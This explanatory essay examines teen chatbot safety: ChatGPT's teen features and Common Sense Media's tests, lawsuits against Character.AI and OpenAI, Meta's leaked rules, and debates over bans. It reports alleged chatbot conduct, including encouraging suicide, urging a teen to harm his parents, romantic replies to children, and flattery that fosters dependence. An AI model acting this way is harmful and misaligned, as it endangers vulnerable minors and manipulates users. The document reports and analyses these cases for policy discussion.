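ChatGPT's September 2025 parental controls let parents link to a teenager's account, set quiet hours, manage features such as memory and receive alerts about acute distress, but not read the chats. After testing ChatGPT with these controls, Common Sense Media credited it with "meaningful progress" but found it less safe in long conversations. FOSI found delays in enforcing the controls and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

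ChatGPT for Teens followed in August 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger protections by default, break reminders, alerts about eating disorders and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence. On the same day, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky (2026) welcomed a separate experience for minors but asked for evidence that it worked. Their organisation later tested the product and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

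| What she asks for | What OpenAI offers | What Common Sense Media found |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults that suit a child's age | Teen protections switch on automatically for known or suspected minors | No detectable difference between accounts aged 13 and 17 |
| Limits on personalisation | Parents can turn off memory | Memory is on by default |
| Pauses | Break reminders and quiet hours | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts; changing the device's time zone defeats quiet hours |
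| Pointing to other people | Rules that favour real-world support | In crisis tests, 94 percent of replies involved a trusted adult, up from 87, but only 23 percent named a hotline, down from 33 |
| A connected parent | Linked accounts and alerts | More than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts |
| A way to contest age prediction | A selfie check for adults in teen mode | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to teen mode |
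| Independent testing | Some results for under-18s in OpenAI's own safety documents | No data on how well each feature works |

The before-and-after comparisons need some caution, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. The alert results need more caution, because OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long. However, other accounts that had been linked long enough produced no alerts either. Alerts also aren't safe for every child. One of the invented teenagers had an abusive father and was terrified that ChatGPT would contact him.

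Personalisation may be moving away from what Vaishnavi J wants. Torney and Radesky noted that teenagers could make ChatGPT's style warmer and more enthusiastic, and worried that this would strengthen attachment whatever the chatbot said about its feelings. The later assessment did not test those settings, so the question is still open.

ChatGPT's answer to a tester who confessed a crush on it shows how hard her advice on tone is to apply. ChatGPT said there was no need to be embarrassed, explained that it couldn't return the feelings and offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way". This is close to the gentle refusal she recommends, but Common Sense Media criticised it for keeping the friendship open. ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when a tester described a risky stranger or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT itself.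 The reply was incomplete by her own standard of friendship, because it didn't suggest talking to anyone else.

ChatGPT also did poorly on a version of her secrecy scenario. A tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell no one. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, though it recommended talking to an adult.

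Another change shows why a company needs more than one measure. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a serious crisis prompt contained a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards only 13 percent did, which meant that ChatGPT had mostly stopped asking teenagers in danger whether they were all right. The drop might look like progress to someone worried about chatbots that prolong conversations, though many replies still ended by offering to continue the chat.

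OpenAI has begun to publish test results for under-18s, covering areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. The results do not cover emotional dependence, even though the company now has a rule that ChatGPT should not encourage it.

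## What does she say about lawsuits, leaked company rules and bans?

Lawsuits, leaked documents and the threat of bans have pushed chatbot companies to do more for minors. OpenAI, for example, introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Vaishnavi J accepts that such pressure gets companies' attention but doubts that it leads to the right changes.

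### The main cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that he died by suicide as a result of extensive, intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Google doesn't own Character.AI, but it had reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire the founders and license the company's technology (Michigan Public, 2024).

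Families in Texas sued Character.AI that December, alleging, among other harms, that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents. One mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company had pressed her to accept private arbitration and then refused to take part. She also said it had made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him.

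Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Productivity. In July the company told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that it had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' suits over alleged injuries to minors. No court will now decide whether the chatbots caused the harm alleged in those cases.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the case is still open. They alleged that ChatGPT had given their son links to expert help but had also advised and encouraged him to take his own life. Their claims are wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product without proof that it was careless. They also say OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations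 about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' suit with 12 others for shared pre-trial work, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Some of the others concern adults. In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, has since filed more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

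Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. A year earlier, Vaishnavi J had criticised "unflagging agreeableness" for much the same reason.

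### Remedies instead of fines

In her September 2025 essay, Vaishnavi J mentions the lawsuits against OpenAI, Replika and Character.AI as background to OpenAI's new protections, but doesn't discuss the merits of any case. She writes that bad headlines and lawsuits "forced" the company to put teen safety on its agenda.

Earlier that month, Navaroli had asked her about lawsuits such as Louisiana's, which accuses the gaming platform Roblox of doing too little to stop the exploitation of children. Speaking about litigation in general, not the Character.AI families' cases, she said the United States makes progress largely through lawsuits as well as regulation. She also values discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, because people learn so much from it. But she thinks reporters concentrate on the "bombshells" and pay too little attention to what a company will have to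 change.

Vaishnavi J said a fine is "a drop in the bucket" for a large company but could put a small one out of business. Navaroli recalled companies estimating a possible fine, budgeting for it and carrying on. Vaishnavi J agreed that companies treat fines as a cost of business. She wants plaintiffs to propose concrete remedies and warned against using litigation as a "cudgel" or a source of sensational moments.

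This is good advice for a state attorney general, whose purpose is to change how a company behaves. It fits bereaved parents less well because they may also want compensation, an explanation or a public finding of responsibility, which better product design doesn't provide.

She also seems to undervalue the headlines, which by her own account helped get OpenAI to act. A lawsuit can change the debate long before anyone agrees on a remedy. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* lists further cases in Texas and Colorado, an investigation by the Texas attorney general, and discussion of chatbots in Senate hearings on online harms, all after Garcia's suit. The center backed the case and has a reason to stress its influence, and some of this might have happened anyway.

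Her point about remedies is stronger once a case ends, because a settlement sets no precedent. Other children may gain little from it unless it also makes the company change its product and lets outsiders check the result. She did not tell Navaroli what a good remedy for a chatbot would be, but her other proposals suggest that a court could require independent tests of long, intimate conversations with simulated teenagers and make the company publish the results.

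Some plaintiffs' lawyers are already working on this. Tech Justice Law published a guide called *Designing Technology Remedies* in May 2026. Coordination may be difficult, though, because nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI and could order different changes.

Vaishnavi J does not appear to have commented publicly on the Garcia or Texas lawsuits by name. She came closest on Pondering AI in late 2024, when the host asked about a child who had recently died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Neither of them named the child, but the timing suggests it was Setzer. She called the death "really awful" and said that designing for safety from the start might have prevented something like it in several ways. Her first example was repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot is not human, a modest safeguard against the kind of relationship Garcia described.

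### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that listed what the company's chatbots could and could not say. Hendrix (2025), in *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*, recounts that one line allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. The document did forbid describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. According to the news summary *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Meta replied that the standards conflicted with its broader policies and that it had changed them.

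When Navaroli raised the leak, Vaishnavi J said she was a former Meta employee who had not worked there for a long time and spoke only for herself. She called it interesting but "really incomplete" to read a content policy without knowing how the company applied it. A reader of the leaked rules could not tell whether Meta's systems looked for violations in advance, which cases they handled automatically or when a person stepped in.

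A reader also could not see the remediation, meaning what the product does when a rule applies. She gave the example of a rule against sexual language towards a young child, where the chatbot might give no answer, deflect, send the child to an adult, or offer guidance and education. Navaroli compared this to their time at Twitter, where moderators could at first only keep a post up or take it down, and later gained options in between. Chatbots need a range of responses even more, because the company's own product has to reply.

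This is a useful way to read most content policies, but it doesn't address the main objection to this one. Her example was a prohibition, whereas the line that caused the outrage allowed romantic replies to children. Under that rule the chatbot has nothing to refuse or deflect, so better enforcement would only make it follow a bad rule more reliably.

More context could have helped Meta if it had shown that another policy overrode the permission or kept children away from the chatbots concerned. Meta's claim that the standards conflicted with its broader policies supports that possibility. But contradictory written rules on romance with children are a serious problem in themselves, and Meta responded by changing the text.

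Her warning about "gotcha moments" applies better to what came next. In January 2026, filings in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta led to claims that Mark Zuckerberg had personally rejected parental controls for teenagers' chats with AI characters. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) points out that the filing showed only that unnamed employees had said so internally. Even so, discovery, the legal process that generates the headlines she distrusts, also gave lawyers some of the missing context about how Meta made its decisions.

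The leak also had practical effects. Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta for a copy of the full document and urged it to stop giving minors access to its chatbots until it could show that they would not endanger children's privacy and safety. In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). The leak gave an incomplete picture, but it seems to have helped bring about this change to the product.

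### Why she opposes a ban

Vaishnavi J told Navaroli that leaks and scandals send people "barreling down this path" towards banning all AI companions before they understand the problem. She blames the knowledge gap between technology companies and the officials who regulate them, which she thinks AI is widening. She said this can lead to laws that people litigate and debate endlessly but that don't make children safer.

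Her examples come from the UK's Online Safety Act. She argued that guidance on bullying from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was so broad that a company might have to restrict too much speech to be sure of complying. She also said that if age checks cut teenagers off from information about health, identity or sexuality, the people who designed the policy and the product have failed, and that regulators share the blame if their guidance isn't detailed enough. She supports age checks, but thinks they should often change what a young person sees instead of shutting them out.

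On Pondering AI she repeated her complaint that bans let companies avoid responsibility. She added that children will become adults, and no "magic switch" will teach them how to use a chatbot. This argument is good for general chatbots but weak for companions, because a teenager can learn a great deal about AI from homework and coding without ever having a chatbot as a romantic partner.

Common Sense Media takes a much stricter view than Vaishnavi J. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, produced with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, rated the platform's risk "Unacceptable" and concluded that nobody under 18 should use it, even though it has some guardrails for teenagers. After an earlier lawsuit against the company, Common Sense Media had urged lawmakers, courts and regulators to hold AI companies accountable when they fall short, and it did not share her worry about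 turning litigation into a weapon.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. When Pondering AI's host asked about warning labels for social media, Vaishnavi J said that society doesn't merely label products that are "fundamentally unsafe". Government and industry regulate access to them. So she accepts limits on access when a product is dangerous enough, and the remaining question is whether companions are that dangerous. Common Sense Media has the better argument about Character.AI as it stood in 2025. Given what the ParentsTogether testers found there that year, it would have been unreasonable to expect parents to wait for a redesign. But that judgement applies to one product at one time, and it doesn't show that nobody could build a companion suitable for a 16-year-old.

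Her alternatives are meant to close the knowledge gap. She would survey young people across the country instead of waiting for companies to release data, which the law sometimes prevents them from doing. Outside groups would do their own red teaming, since that doesn't require a company's records. Companies would also design with teenagers from an early stage. She told Navaroli that Instagram's "restrict" tool grew out of talking with teenagers who were being bullied. They wanted to limit the bully's access to them without blocking the bully and ending the relationship.

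These are sensible ways to find out what to change, but none of them makes a company change it. They also may not lead to her conclusions. Common Sense Media tested products from the outside, as she recommends, and decided that minors should not use them.

Other opponents of bans want much less from companies than she does. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, argues in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) that bans would block legitimate uses, require intrusive age checks and often cover general chatbots as well. It prefers better parental controls. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) also tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or regulate time limits. Vaishnavi J also opposes bans, but unlike ITIF she treats agreeableness and constant availability as central design problems.

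Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes a middle option between a ban and voluntary redesign. Companies would need approval before launching a companion, and regulators could recall one already on the market, as they can with drugs and medical devices. This addresses her complaint that bans excuse companies, because the maker would have to fix the product or lose its market. But regulators would need to understand chatbots well enough to judge them, and she describes a shortage of that expertise.

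Many US politicians prefer a ban. In 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion platforms and require general chatbots to verify users' ages and disclose that they are not human. Winsome Marketing's *Congress Bans AI Companions For Children* (2026) describes the vote, but its title overstates the result, since a committee cannot pass a law.

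The bill illustrates her concern about technical knowledge. Far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.AI, and some talk to ChatGPT about their feelings. A ban that depends on how a company sells its chatbot would probably miss much of the behaviour that worries the ban's supporters. If they widened the ban, it would also take away tutoring and homework help.

### What happened when Character.AI shut minors out

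Character.AI's ban provides the best evidence so far of what a ban does. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It set a deadline of 25 November and promised a separate experience for minors. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about how the company would check ages.

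Vaishnavi J does not object in principle to a company keeping young users out. She told Pondering AI that a business with young users can either do that or design for them. But Character.AI acted under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, after its earlier protections for teenagers had not satisfied its critics. People who favour tougher measures can fairly say that the threat of punishment achieved what advice on design had not.

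Some teenagers took the ban badly. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old who said she was losing the memories she had with her chatbots, and another teenager who "cried over it for days". One used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. A few quotations can't show how common such grief was, but they support both sides, because attachments that strong are a reason to keep children off the platform and also a reason not to cut them off suddenly. Vaishnavi J prefers adding friction gradually and pointing users towards other people, which would have been useful here even as part of a ban.

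Other teenagers looked for a replacement. In June 2026 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism described Reddit threads full of young users asking for alternatives, and smaller developers competing to attract them. On one site, Seewa.AI, users could upload photographs, and about a third carried the tag "intimate". Its operator said his moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material. The Bureau did not verify his account. An expert told the Bureau that small platforms like this were "slipping through the cracks" of the UK's online safety law.

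This is what Vaishnavi J would expect from a measure that removes children from one product without making others safer. It doesn't prove that the change did more harm than good, because nobody has counted how many teenagers moved to riskier sites and how many stopped. It is also limited evidence against a legal ban, because Character.AI's restriction applied only to its own product, while a ban would cover its rivals too. Both a ban and her own design standards would be hard to enforce against tiny companies, which may be based abroad and can appear faster than a regulator can find them.

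Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits and the loss of its teenage users may have hurt it badly, but it is impossible to say how much of the failure they explain. The filing therefore does not clearly confirm her warning that penalties can kill a smaller company. Harrison Dupré notes that Character.AI had no revenue when investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023, and its founders and dozens of other staff left for Google the following year. Garcia's supporters could also reply that a company should not survive by leaving families to bear the harm its product causes.

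Character.AI kept operating during the bankruptcy while it looked for a buyer, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property. A new owner could let minors back into open-ended chat unless a law or settlement prevents it, so a legal ban has one clear advantage over a company's own promise.
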